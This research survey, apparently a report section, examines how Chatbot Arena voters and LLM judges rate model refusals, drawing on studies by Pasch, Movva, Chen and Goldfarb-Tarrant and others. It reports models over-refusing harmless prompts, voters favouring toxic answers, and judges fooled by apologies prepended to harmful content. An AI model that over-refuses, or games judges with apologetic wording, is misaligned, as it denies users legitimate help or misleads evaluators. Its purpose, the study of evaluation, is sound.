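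A request that every model should refuse is even less useful than a request for movie recommendations. If both models refuse, the judge has two similar refusals to compare and will often call it a tie, and the benchmark's maker has then paid for a comparison that doesn't show which model is better. Suppose a strong model has a 60% win rate against a weaker one on ordinary prompts, counting ties as half a win. If the maker replaces 50 of 500 prompts with requests that both models refuse, and the judge calls all 50 a tie, the strong model's win rate falls to 59% (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50).

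A request that only one of the models refuses does distinguish them, but it may rank them in the wrong order. If the stronger model refuses and the judge prefers any answer to a refusal, the weaker model wins. The request then makes the benchmark look worse at identifying strong models, even though it reveals a real difference in behavior. A benchmark maker who selects prompts for how well they reproduce an overall ranking could therefore drop it without considering safety.

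Li and colleagues selected prompts for the seven qualities, without testing each prompt in this way, and then found that prompts with more of the qualities separated models better. In its blog post on Arena-Hard, Arena describes the same pattern for pairs such as two sizes of Claude and two Mistral models. The instructions for grading prompts also favor prompts that separate models, because the grader has to judge how well a prompt can assess the capabilities of advanced AI assistants. Refusing an obviously harmful request takes little capability, so even a weak model can do it.

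The benchmark makers had good reasons to filter prompts. Li and colleagues measured how well Arena-Hard and two random samples of 500 Arena prompts agreed with Chatbot Arena's ranking. Their measure gives credit for a pair of models only when both rankings separate the pair with confidence. Arena-Hard scored 84.2%, and the random samples scored 57.5% and 66.1%. At the 3% rate, each random sample would have contained about 15 flagged prompts, too few to explain much of the gap. Most of the improvement must have come from removing easy and vague prompts, and the loss of harmful ones was largely a side effect.

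### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's prompts are the least filtered of the four benchmarks. Chiang and colleagues let visitors write the prompts because they want a varied set that reflects real use. OpenAI's moderation service, which they use to prevent misuse, flagged 3% of user requests.

Arena's prompts are so varied that even this small share exceeds any single topic's. Chiang and colleagues found 600 topics in the data, and the biggest accounted for only 1% of prompts. If the 3% rate also holds for the roughly 240,000 conversations with votes, about 7,200 of them involved a flagged request, many times more than all the prompts in the three fixed sets combined. Chatbot Arena is therefore the best of the four for studying how judges react to refusals.

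The 3% figure may not apply to chatbots in general. Chiang and colleagues expect most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. Some of them probably test whether a model will refuse, while others may stick to coding problems and riddles.

The figure may also be out of date. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* presents 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. It sorts recent prompts into overlapping categories, including hard prompts (37.3%), coding (25.8%), creative writing (11.7%) and maths (6.9%). It has no safety category, and the main data fields it describes don't include a moderation label. Researchers who want a newer figure would have to run a classifier on the conversations.

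By then, the share of coding prompts had grown substantially and the share of creative writing had fallen. If this reflects a real change in what people ask, the share of harmful requests may have fallen too, since few coding questions are harmful. But people have also become much more familiar with chatbots and with ways to get around their restrictions.

The May 2025 site redesign also changed what counts as a prompt. Visitors can now continue a conversation with two new models after voting, and LMArena gives both models the winning response as context. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds. If one model refuses a borderline request, another answers it, and the visitor votes for the answer, the next two models receive a conversation that includes the answer but not the refusal. This could make them more likely to comply as well. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model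 instead receives the previous response from its own side.

It is also unclear whether votes on flagged prompts count toward the ranking. Chiang and colleagues write that they flag unsafe conversations but do not mention excluding them. The LMArena (2025) leaderboard policy, last updated that September, covers which models qualify, how the site pairs them and how it removes personal information before sharing data, but has no rule on unsafe prompts. If the site excluded votes on those prompts, its ranking would depend even less on how models handle harmful requests than the 3% suggests.

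### What moderation flags miss

A moderation flag is a rough guide to whether a model should refuse. Moderation classifiers detect signs of unsafe content, such as threats, hatred or sexual material, and borderline requests often have none. A classifier could easily pass the question about opening a front door without a key and the request for ten café reviews by invented customers, because both are polite and neither mentions violence, though most people would consider the reviews dishonest.

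The reason for a refusal may also not appear in the text. For example, a request for someone's daily schedule might come from a personal assistant or a stalker. A visitor can also split a harmful task into several messages that each look innocent, and a classifier that reads them one at a time would miss the task's purpose. Classifiers also tend to work better in English than in less common languages, and 23% of the conversations that Chiang and colleagues collected were not in English.

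A classifier might also flag a scene from a crime novel, a historian's question about a massacre, or a message from someone describing abuse and asking for help. Refusing these would often be wrong, so the flagged 3% probably includes some requests that a model should answer.

Both kinds of error affect the measured share:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{true share} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

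Estimating the true share of harmful prompts from the flagged share requires the classifier's recall (the share of harmful prompts it flags) and precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful). Two invented examples show how much these matter. If recall is 50% and precision is 80%, a flagged share of 3% implies a true share of 4.8%. If recall is 90% and precision is 50%, the true share is only about 1.7%. The 3% is therefore weak evidence of the true share unless we know how accurate the classifier was on Arena's prompts.

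Changing the classifier can greatly change the reported share of prompts in a category. LMArena reports that the share in its "instruction following" category dropped mainly because it had switched the model that assigns the labels. On a small test set, the old model had a precision of 0.566 and a recall of 0.886, while the new one had a precision of 0.886 and a recall of 0.698. By the formula above, the reported share would be about 1.57 times the true share with the old model and about 0.79 times with the new one, so the category would shrink by about half even if the prompts stayed the same. A newer figure for flagged prompts would therefore be comparable with the 3% only if it came from the same classifier with the same settings.

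Borderline requests are even harder to count, because there is no agreed true share to compare an estimate with. A classifier that gives each prompt a yes or a no hides people's disagreement about it, and a stricter threshold would only change which prompts are flagged. It would be better to have several people judge whether a model should comply with each prompt, then report how often they disagree. That would be feasible for a fixed set of 500 or 805 prompts.

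Until someone does this, refusals are another way to find borderline requests on Chatbot Arena. If a model cites ethics when it declines an unflagged prompt, either the model was too cautious or the classifier missed something. The next section covers how often this happens.

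## How do Chatbot Arena voters treat refusals?

Chatbot Arena voters usually vote against refusals. In the most detailed study, ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons and lost 51%, while normal answers won 36% and lost 33%. Refusals did a little better when a moderation classifier flagged the prompt, but they still lost far more often than they won. These results may not reflect how people in general judge refusals, because the voters also wrote the requests.

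### How Pasch identified refusals

Pasch published the study in January 2025 and revised it that May. It uses a public set of 57,477 Arena comparisons between models from 2023 and 2024. Pasch kept the 49,938 in which the visitor sent only one prompt before voting, so that later messages couldn't influence the vote. This excludes visitors who argued with a refusal or reworded their request before voting.

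That left almost 100,000 responses, too many to read, so Pasch trained a classifier to sort them. Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", found about 6,700 comparisons, and labelled both responses in 1,750 of them by hand. Each response got one of five labels: normal answer, ethical refusal, technical refusal, ethical disclaimer or technical disclaimer. A response that declined but still gave part of an answer counted as a disclaimer. Pasch labelled a response as ethical if its reasons included both ethics and the model's own limits.

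The classifier gave the same label as Pasch for 88% of responses it hadn't seen in training. That is good for five categories, but the labels are one person's judgment. Pasch also had GPT-4 Turbo label the same responses. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Pasch then reviewed 50 of the disagreements and sided with the human label in 49, though an independent reviewer would have been more convincing.

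Labelling errors probably make refusals look more popular than they are. If 10% of the answers labelled as ethical refusals were really normal answers, which won 36% of the time, the real refusals would have won only about 5% of the time ((8 − 0.1 × 36)/0.9 ≈ 4.9). The search phrases are also in English, so the classifier may miss many refusals in other languages.

### Win rates by type of response

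| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

The last column, calculated from Pasch's rounded percentages, covers only comparisons with a winner. The other win rates count ties as non-wins.

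These figures include every kind of opponent. Both types of response did worse when the other model answered normally, with ethical refusals winning only 4% of the time and ethical disclaimers 27%. The disclaimers' good overall record therefore comes partly from facing models that refused. Even so, if someone asks how to cheat in a video game, a response that objects to the unfairness and then explains the trick is likely to get far more votes than one that declines.

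The penalty for refusing remains after accounting for the possibility that weaker models refuse more often and would have lost anyway. Pasch used a linear regression that controls for which two models were competing, the opponent's type of response, the length of both responses and how closely each matched the prompt. An ethical refusal was associated with a win rate about 37 percentage points lower and a loss rate 32 points higher. For a technical refusal, the win rate was 21 points lower and the loss rate 16 points higher.

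The 37 points shouldn't be taken too literally, because subtracting them from the normal answers' 36% win rate would give a rate below zero. A linear regression can produce this result because its predictions have no lower limit. The unadjusted gap between normal answers and ethical refusals is 28 points. The regression's estimate is probably larger partly because it adjusts for opponents that also refused, which are easier to beat.

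Pasch suggests that voters find technical refusals more understandable, while ethical ones can seem overcautious or patronizing. The quality of the other answer could also explain some of the difference. If one model declines to give today's gold price, the other may invent a price, and some voters will notice. But when a model refuses to write a rude joke, the other answer is often the joke the voter wanted. The votes alone can't separate these explanations, because Arena doesn't ask voters for their reasons.

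### Longer refusals

Among the 2,655 ethical refusals, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, with a standard error of about 3 points. Refusals closer in meaning to the prompt also did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. For technical refusals, similarity to the prompt was associated with a win rate 2.5 points higher, but length made no significant difference.

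Pasch concludes that developers should avoid stock phrases and have models explain their refusals or suggest alternatives. This is plausible because "I can't help with that" gives a voter nothing to like. But a gain of 9 points would more than double the average ethical refusal's win rate, and a model may not be able to achieve that just by writing longer refusals. If the standard deviation is for all responses, most of which are full answers, it is a lot of extra text for a refusal.

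Some long refusals may also contain real help. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens, some of them from the start of the prompt, so it would miss an answer that comes late in a long response. Even if length itself persuades voters, style control would remove part of that benefit from a model's rating.

### Flagged and unflagged prompts

Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on every prompt that had led to an ethical refusal, and it did not flag 70% of them. Many of the unflagged prompts were jokes, hypothetical scenarios or questions about cheating in games. The models were probably over-refusing in some of these cases, although such classifiers also miss many harmful requests.

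| Prompt that the model refused | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Flagged as illicit | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Flagged as illicit and violent | 199 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Flagged as violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Flagged as harassment | 98 | 11% | 45% | 44% |
| Flagged as sexual | 42 | 5% | 57% | 38% |
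| Flagged as hate | 41 | 17% | 44% | 39% |

The results for individual categories may be unreliable. The two illicit rows have identical results despite covering different numbers of prompts, and so do the rows for violence and sexual content. Two such matches suggest a copying error rather than a coincidence. If the illicit results are correct, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won, even on requests for help with something illegal.

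The overall difference between flagged and unflagged prompts is more reliable. The gap between 11% and 7% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Pasch interprets it as a sign that voters accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly inappropriate.

However, the same split could appear even if voters didn't care about the request at all. When a prompt is clearly harmful, the other model is more likely to refuse too, which makes a tie more likely and gives each model an equal chance of winning. Let $x$ be the share of ethical refusals that face another refusal. Suppose a refusal facing an answer always wins 4%, loses 64% and ties 32%, while a refusal facing another refusal wins 20%, loses 20% and ties 60%. Only the 4% comes from Pasch's data. The results in percent would be:

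$$\text{won} = 4(1-x) + 20x, \qquad \text{lost} = 64(1-x) + 20x, \qquad \text{tied} = 32(1-x) + 60x$$

| Prompts | Assumed share facing another refusal | Won / lost / tied in this scenario | Won / lost / tied in the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | 20% | 7 / 55 / 38 | 7 / 55 / 38 |
| Flagged | 45% | 11 / 44 / 45 | 11 / 43 / 45 |
| Flagged as illicit | 68% | 15 / 34 / 51 | 15 / 34 / 51 |

Voters in this scenario are equally hostile to every refusal, yet the results are almost the same as the real ones. This doesn't show that the scenario is true, since adjusting the invented numbers can easily produce a close fit. But it does make the split weak evidence that voters respect justified refusals. Settling the question would require the win rate of refusals on flagged prompts when the other model complied, which the study doesn't give.

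### When one response is toxic

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that groups a benchmark's prompts by the skill they require, then ranks models separately on each group. In Arena data covering 64 models, small, early open models such as Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on a group supposedly about ethical and inclusive communication. Many of the prompts in this group were toxic requests that the stronger models had refused. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 19.5% of the group's prompts, compared with 4.7% in the whole dataset.

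Zeng and colleagues then ran the classifier on the responses and selected comparisons in which it flagged exactly one of the two. The toxic response won 50.9% of these comparisons, the other response won 28.0%, and 21.1% were ties. Excluding ties, the toxic response won about 64%. On the sensitive prompts, it won 86.8% and lost only 2.6%. Those percentages match 33 wins and one loss in 38 comparisons, so the sample may be tiny.

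These results are better evidence than Pasch's that voters often prefer a harmful answer to a safe one, because each comparison pairs a safe response with a toxic one. But the safe response could be a milder joke or a careful answer rather than a refusal, and the toxic response could be a violent scene in a story, which isn't necessarily harmful compliance. This mixture may be why safe responses won 28% here while ethical refusals won only 11% on flagged prompts, since a safe answer that engages with the request probably does better than a refusal.

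### Votes from 2024 and 2025

Newer chatbots may refuse less often or more gracefully than those in Pasch's data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analyzed two later Arena releases, one with about 100,000 conversations, mostly from the summer of 2024, and another with 140,000, released in 2025. They kept only English prompts and tried to remove questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems.

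In a study not designed to examine refusals, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that described the difference between two responses using about four features from a list of 32. They then used a language model to put each feature into words and a regression to estimate its effect on the vote, controlling for length and excluding ties. Refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering the chance of winning the vote by 31 percentage points. This is evidence that the refusal penalty doesn't depend on Pasch's labels or classifier.

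The 31 points can't be compared directly with Pasch's 37. Movva and colleagues calculate the difference between a response's chance of winning when it refuses and when its opponent refuses. If the two cases are symmetrical, a 31-point gap means the refusing side wins about 35% of decisive comparisons and loses about 65%. In Pasch's data, ethical and technical refusals together won only about 20% of decisive comparisons, so the newer penalty appears milder.

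That could mean that models have become better at refusing, or that voters have become more tolerant. But the two methods also differ. The refusal feature was active in 16% of comparisons, while a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so the feature probably also detects responses that were merely evasive. Movva and colleagues also combined the 2024 and 2025 votes, so their analysis can't show a trend.

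In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared Chatbot Arena votes with the traits of the responses in 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of traits and had it mark which response showed more of each. Refusing to answer was among the five traits that voters disliked most, along with being concise, having an avoidant tone, admitting limitations and ending with a follow-up question.

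Its score was only −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of comparisons in which the trait applies, so a rare trait scores near zero even if voters strongly dislike it. If one response refused more than the other in about 9% of comparisons, kappa would be about −0.56, and the refusing response would win roughly 22% of decisive comparisons. This rough estimate is close to the 20% in Pasch's data, but Pasch's figure isn't independent of Movva and colleagues' result, because both teams used the same 2024 release.

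Movva and colleagues also read examples in which the refusal feature was especially strong. Most were correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an unsafe answer, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Voters also disliked responses that avoided sexual descriptions, by 14 points, and still did after the researchers removed every comparison with an explicit refusal. Some voters therefore seem to want the explicit content itself and don't just dislike being turned down.

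Movva and colleagues tested how much these votes affect the ranking by reversing votes on examples with a strong refusal feature and recalculating the models' ratings. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Reversing the votes assumes that the refusals deserved to win, which is reasonable for clearly toxic requests but more doubtful for borderline ones.

### Voters choose their own requests

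In all of these studies, the person who judges a refusal is the person whose request the model refused, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this limitation. Someone who asks for an insulting poem about a colleague usually wants the poem. The colleague might prefer the refusal but doesn't vote. Some of the refusals' wins may come from visitors who are only testing whether a model will refuse, but the votes don't record which visitors those are.

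Visitors may also choose their requests with refusals in mind. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) applies a discrete choice model to LMArena data. Economists use such models to estimate how much people value a product's features from the options they pick. In the paper's model, users first choose between a safe and a risky prompt, then choose the language model with the best response, given that some may refuse.

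Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models give better responses than open-source ones but refuse more often. This lets weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, proprietary models could gain market share because their rivals would lose this advantage. Arena visitors can't choose which models they get in an anonymous comparison, so these market shares are presumably modeled rather than observed. Still, the argument is a good reason to doubt that risky prompts come from typical users, since the people who write them may be the ones who care most about getting an answer.

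Not all groups of judges dislike justified refusals. Movva and colleagues applied their method to Anthropic's crowdworker data on helpful and harmless assistants, and found that engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing was associated with a win rate 14 points lower. The crowdworkers had different instructions and saw different models than Arena voters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who was judging. A later section covers experiments that avoid self-selection by assigning both the request and the response.

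Side-by-side comparison may also make refusals look worse than they would in ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines what people write back to chatbots in two sets of chat logs. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in the LMSYS logs and less than 1% in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The refusal rate was about the same whether users' feedback was positive or negative, so refusals don't seem to be a major source of complaints. But people who dislike a refusal may leave, which wouldn't appear as negative feedback. On Arena, by contrast, a visitor can often see another model answer the request the first one refused.

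Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in their main sample. If many of them enjoy testing models' limits, they could also account for a large part of the refusal penalty, and Pasch's regressions don't control for the individual voter. Researchers could partly check this with the public log that Chen and colleagues used, which covers about 1.8 million comparisons up to August 2024 and includes a flag for refusals and an anonymous identifier for each voter. They could see whether occasional voters penalize refusals as much as the most active ones do, but they couldn't tell ethical refusals from technical ones because the log doesn't include the text of the conversations.

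## Do language-model judges treat refusals as human voters do?

LLM judges are more lenient than Chatbot Arena's voters toward ethical refusals and about as harsh, or harsher, toward technical ones. Both judges in the main study still rejected ethical refusals more often than they preferred them. The gap between judges and voters depends on the judge, and it looks much smaller in a 2026 test with newer models.

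### Judging the same comparisons again

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) reused the 49,938 single-prompt Arena comparisons and the classifier for refusals and disclaimers from the earlier vote study. Two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama 3 70B, received each prompt with the two anonymous responses in MT-Bench's pairwise format and chose the better response or a tie. Since voters and judges assessed the same responses, differences in the prompts or the competing models can't explain any disagreement between them.

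| Response | Voters: won / lost / tied | GPT-4o: won / lost / tied | Llama 3 70B: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30 / 39 / 31 | 43 / 48 / 9 | 44 / 53 / 3 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |

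Ethical refusals won 8% of the time with voters, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, or nearly four times as often with either judge. This exaggerates the difference, because the judges call far fewer ties and so have more wins to give out. Normal answers gained too. Decisive comparisons give a fairer picture, calculated here from the rounded percentages:

| Response | Voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
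|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

On this measure, an ethical refusal is still more than twice as likely to win with either judge as with voters, but most of the apparent gain for technical refusals disappears. Refusals still lose more often than they win under every judge. Even GPT-4o picks the other response in 62% of decisive comparisons.

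Pasch also ran regressions that control for the opponent's response type, the length of both responses and how closely each matched the prompt. The last two rows below combine the published estimates by counting a tie as half a win, which makes them less sensitive to how often each judge calls a tie.

| Effect, in percentage points | Voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal: win rate | −32 | −12 | −23 |
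| Ethical refusal: loss rate | +27 | +6 | +16 |
| Technical refusal: win rate | −20 | −20 | −29 |
| Technical refusal: loss rate | +15 | +18 | +25 |
| Ethical refusal: ties as half a win | −30 | −9 | −20 |
| Technical refusal: ties as half a win | −18 | −19 | −27 |

The voters' 32 points differ from the 37 in the earlier study because that study's regression also controlled for which two models were competing. Voters penalize a model more for citing ethics than for citing its own limits, while both judges do the opposite.

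Adjusting for length leaves out part of Llama's penalty for short refusals. An extra standard deviation of length raised a response's win rate by about 14 points with Llama, 11 with voters and 6 with GPT-4o. Counting both the refusal and the lost length, a refusal one standard deviation shorter than the answer it replaces would lose about 37 points with Llama, 43 with voters and 17 with GPT-4o, which puts Llama closer to the voters than to GPT-4o.

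### Safety training

Pasch calls the judges' leniency a "moderation bias" and suspects that it comes from their own safety training. A judge trained to decline harmful requests may rate an ethical refusal higher because it matches the behavior its developers wanted. This would explain why technical refusals, such as saying that the model has no live data, get little or no such benefit, since they don't show caution about harm.

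The study can't confirm this, as Pasch acknowledges, because it doesn't observe how the judges were trained. It also uses only two judges, both safety-trained. A better test would compare the same judge model before and after safety training.

*RewardBench* (2024), a test for models that score responses, provides some separate evidence about whether judges consider the request or simply favor refusals. Each item contains a prompt and two responses, one of which the model should prefer. The model should prefer the refusal if the prompt is harmful, and the answer if the prompt is harmless but sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Some of its prompts come from XSTest and Do Not Answer, two public collections of test prompts.

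| Judge | Refusal preferred: dangerous requests | Refusal preferred: offensive requests | Refusal preferred: XSTest, harmful | Refusal preferred: Do Not Answer | Answer preferred: XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.5% | 99.5% | 96.8% | 75.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.0% | 91.0% | 93.8% | 64.7% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 58.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.0% | 96.0% | 94.2% | 61.8% | 97.6% |
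| Llama 3 70B | 64.0% | 66.5% | 67.9% | 45.6% | 97.2% |

GPT-4o usually picks the refusal when the prompt is harmful and the answer when it isn't, so its verdicts clearly depend on the request. Llama is as good as GPT-4o at rejecting over-refusals, but it picks the harmful answer about a third of the time on the first three sets and more than half the time on Do Not Answer. Claude 3 Opus is the best of the five judges at choosing justified refusals, but it also picks an over-refusal in 22% of the harmless cases.

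These figures come close to reproducing the Arena results. Averaged over the four harmful sets, GPT-4o prefers the refusal 82% of the time and Llama 61%. On harmless prompts, they prefer it about 5% and 3% of the time. If 43% of the decisive comparisons involving an ethical refusal had prompts like the harmful ones and the rest had harmless prompts, ethical refusals would win 38% with GPT-4o as judge and 28% with Llama. The Arena figures are 38% and 32%. The 43% was chosen to fit GPT-4o's result, so only Llama's result tests the explanation, and the calculation ignores pairs in which both models refused. Still, it suggests that "moderation bias" could largely be judges siding with refusals of harmful requests.

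A share of 43% is plausible, since OpenAI's classifier flagged 30% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals, and such classifiers miss many harmful requests. Pasch doesn't split the judges' verdicts by whether the prompt was harmful, which would test this explanation directly. If GPT-4o were just as lenient on harmless prompts, the explanation would be wrong.

### Apologetic wording

The judges might instead be reacting to the wording of refusals. Many refusals begin with an apology, and a model could learn to associate "I'm sorry" with safe behavior regardless of what follows. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this on 11 judge models, using 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content, including child abuse material.

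Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested judges by adding an apology to a response and changing nothing else. For example, a model asked for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real writes all ten. The altered version opens with an apology and a statement that the model can't respond, then gives the same ten tweets. Neither version is safer, so a judge that compares them should call a tie. They measured how much more often the apologetic version won than lost. The difference was 97 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o and 66 for Llama 3 70B.

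These failures involve pairs of almost identical responses, which are rare in real benchmarks. A more realistic test compared responses from two different models, with the apology added to every response from one of them. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 13 with GPT-4o and 6 with Llama. As in the Arena data, GPT-4o favored responses that resembled refusals more than Llama did.

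Apologies do not raise scores with every judge. Cohere's Command R rated the apologetic model 8 points lower, and apologies barely affected the ratings of the larger Command R Plus. A majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B was more robust overall than individual judges, but apologies still influenced it.

There are two reasons to doubt that apologies explain most of the gap. First, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had judges pick the safer response, whereas MT-Bench has them pick the better one. A judge could take an apology as a sign of safety and still find it unhelpful. Second, technical refusals often apologize too, as in "I'm sorry, I don't have access to real-time data", yet GPT-4o rated them no more favorably than voters did. If an apology alone were enough to improve its ratings, GPT-4o should have rated both kinds of refusal more favorably than voters did.

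General politeness doesn't seem to raise a response's win rate either. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ended responses with an offer of further help, which many refusals include, the win rate changed by no more than 1 point with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo or Llama as the judge. Wording probably contributes to the judges' leniency, especially when the two responses are otherwise close. Researchers could measure its effect by removing the apologies from real Arena refusals and having the same judges repeat the comparisons.

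### Pairs in which both models refuse

Voters called a tie in 41% of comparisons involving an ethical refusal, and GPT-4o did in 19%. Refusals lost about equally often with both, so GPT-4o's lower tie rate is matched almost exactly by a higher win rate for refusals. This may be because voters see two refusals as equally useless, while GPT-4o picks the more polite or better explained one. Each such verdict counts as a win for a refusal, even though GPT-4o didn't choose a refusal over an answer.

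This could account for many of the extra wins. Suppose 30 of every 100 ethical refusals face another ethical refusal, and GPT-4o always picks a winner in those pairs. By symmetry, they produce 15 wins and 15 losses. For voters, the earlier study provides one more number: ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with normal answers. Treating all other opponents as normal answers, the results would divide up as follows:

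| Out of 100 ethical refusals | Voters: won / lost / tied | GPT-4o: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 30 that face another refusal (assumed) | 5 / 5 / 20 | 15 / 15 / 0 |
| 70 that face an answer | 3 / 46 / 21 | 16 / 35 / 19 |
| Total | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 |

In this scenario, nearly half of the wins GPT-4o gives to refusals come from pairs in which both models refused. Excluding those pairs leaves the gap between GPT-4o and human voters as wide as before. When only one model refuses, the refusal wins 31% of the decisive comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 6% of those judged by voters.

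Pairs of refusals can't explain the whole gap between GPT-4o and voters, however many there are. If GPT-4o judged refusals against answers as harshly as voters did, about 59 of every 100 ethical refusals would have to be paired with another one for GPT-4o to give them 31 wins. But voters gave refusals only 8 wins and 51 losses per 100 comparisons. Wins and losses are equal when both sides refuse, so at most 8 of the losses could come from those 59 pairs. The other 41 comparisons would then have to produce at least 43 losses, which is impossible.

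Random errors by the judges don't explain the gap either. Such errors push every win rate toward 50%, which would help unpopular responses. But to raise the win rate of ethical refusals from 14% to 38%, GPT-4o would have to choose at random in about two-thirds of decisive comparisons. The win rate of technical refusals would then have risen from 26% to about 42%, but it reached only 31%.

Safety training therefore seems the most likely main cause, with apologetic wording contributing. However, voters judge refusals of their own requests, while an LLM judge reads refusals of someone else's, and none of these tests can separate the effect of safety training from the effect of this difference. A person reading someone else's request might also be more forgiving of a refusal.

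### Newer judges and other people

GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B are from 2024. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, on 27,734 pairs of responses. It used the sparse autoencoder method from Movva and colleagues' study of Arena votes. The pairs came from an Arena release and two other collections of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment.

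The new judges still favored refusals slightly more than people did. For a feature described as fulfilling harmful or inappropriate requests instead of refusing, the effect on the win rate was about six points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. For a second feature, which covers potentially sensitive requests, the effect was about four points lower with Claude and close to the human result with the other two judges. Claude was the only judge that marked responses down for expressing a personal stance without mentioning an AI's limitations.

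These effects, like those in Movva and colleagues' results, are roughly twice the change in win rate, so six points means a refusal wins only about three percentage points more often with the judge than with people. The gap for GPT-4o in Pasch's data was 24 points.

The evidence doesn't yet show that judges have become more like people. The autoencoder's features are broader than a refusal label, and a feature that also picks up mildly evasive answers will show smaller differences. PRISM and Community Alignment also recruited their participants, who may have been less annoyed by refusals than Arena's visitors. Separating these explanations would require running the 2026 judges on the original 49,938 comparisons.

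Wedgwood and colleagues also found that a judge's preference for refusals can look like favoritism. GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, the feature for harmful requests was active. Presumably the OpenAI model had often refused and GPT-5.1 preferred the refusal. A judge that shares a refusal policy with one competitor could therefore favor it without recognizing its style.

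People's dislike of refusals also seems to vary between models and groups of users, so judges have no single human penalty to match. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used ordinary chat logs to compare what people did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after the same model answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, a refusal clearly made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

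People are also inconsistent when two answers are close. Feng and colleagues applied their consistency test to human evaluators, who contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. This inconsistency matters most when comparing two refusals, or a refusal with a vague, evasive answer.

### Effects on benchmark scores

AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard may penalize ethical refusals less than Chatbot Arena does, because they use LLM judges. Suppose two models are equally good, but one refuses an extra 5% of prompts on ethical grounds. Counting ties as half a win, the regressions imply that its win rate would fall by about 1.5 percentage points with human voters, 1.0 with Llama 3 70B and 0.4 with GPT-4o. These drops equal about 10, 7 and 3 points on Arena's rating scale. The model would lose slightly more because refusals are short.

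These figures apply to Arena's mix of prompts, though. If judges are lenient mainly toward refusals of harmful requests, that leniency would rarely appear on the three fixed prompt sets, where most refusals are probably over-refusals or technical refusals. *RewardBench* suggests that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo would reject at least 95% of over-refusals, and Pasch's data suggest that judges treat technical refusals no more leniently than voters do. An overcautious model may therefore still be penalized when the judge is a language model.

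Pasch also tested only MT-Bench's judging prompt. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use different prompts, so the gap there is probably in the same direction but may differ in size.

Changing the judge can matter more than changing the prompt set. The four judges tested for Arena-Hard include Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which differ by about 30 points in how often they choose a justified refusal. A model that declines a borderline request could win with one and lose with the other.

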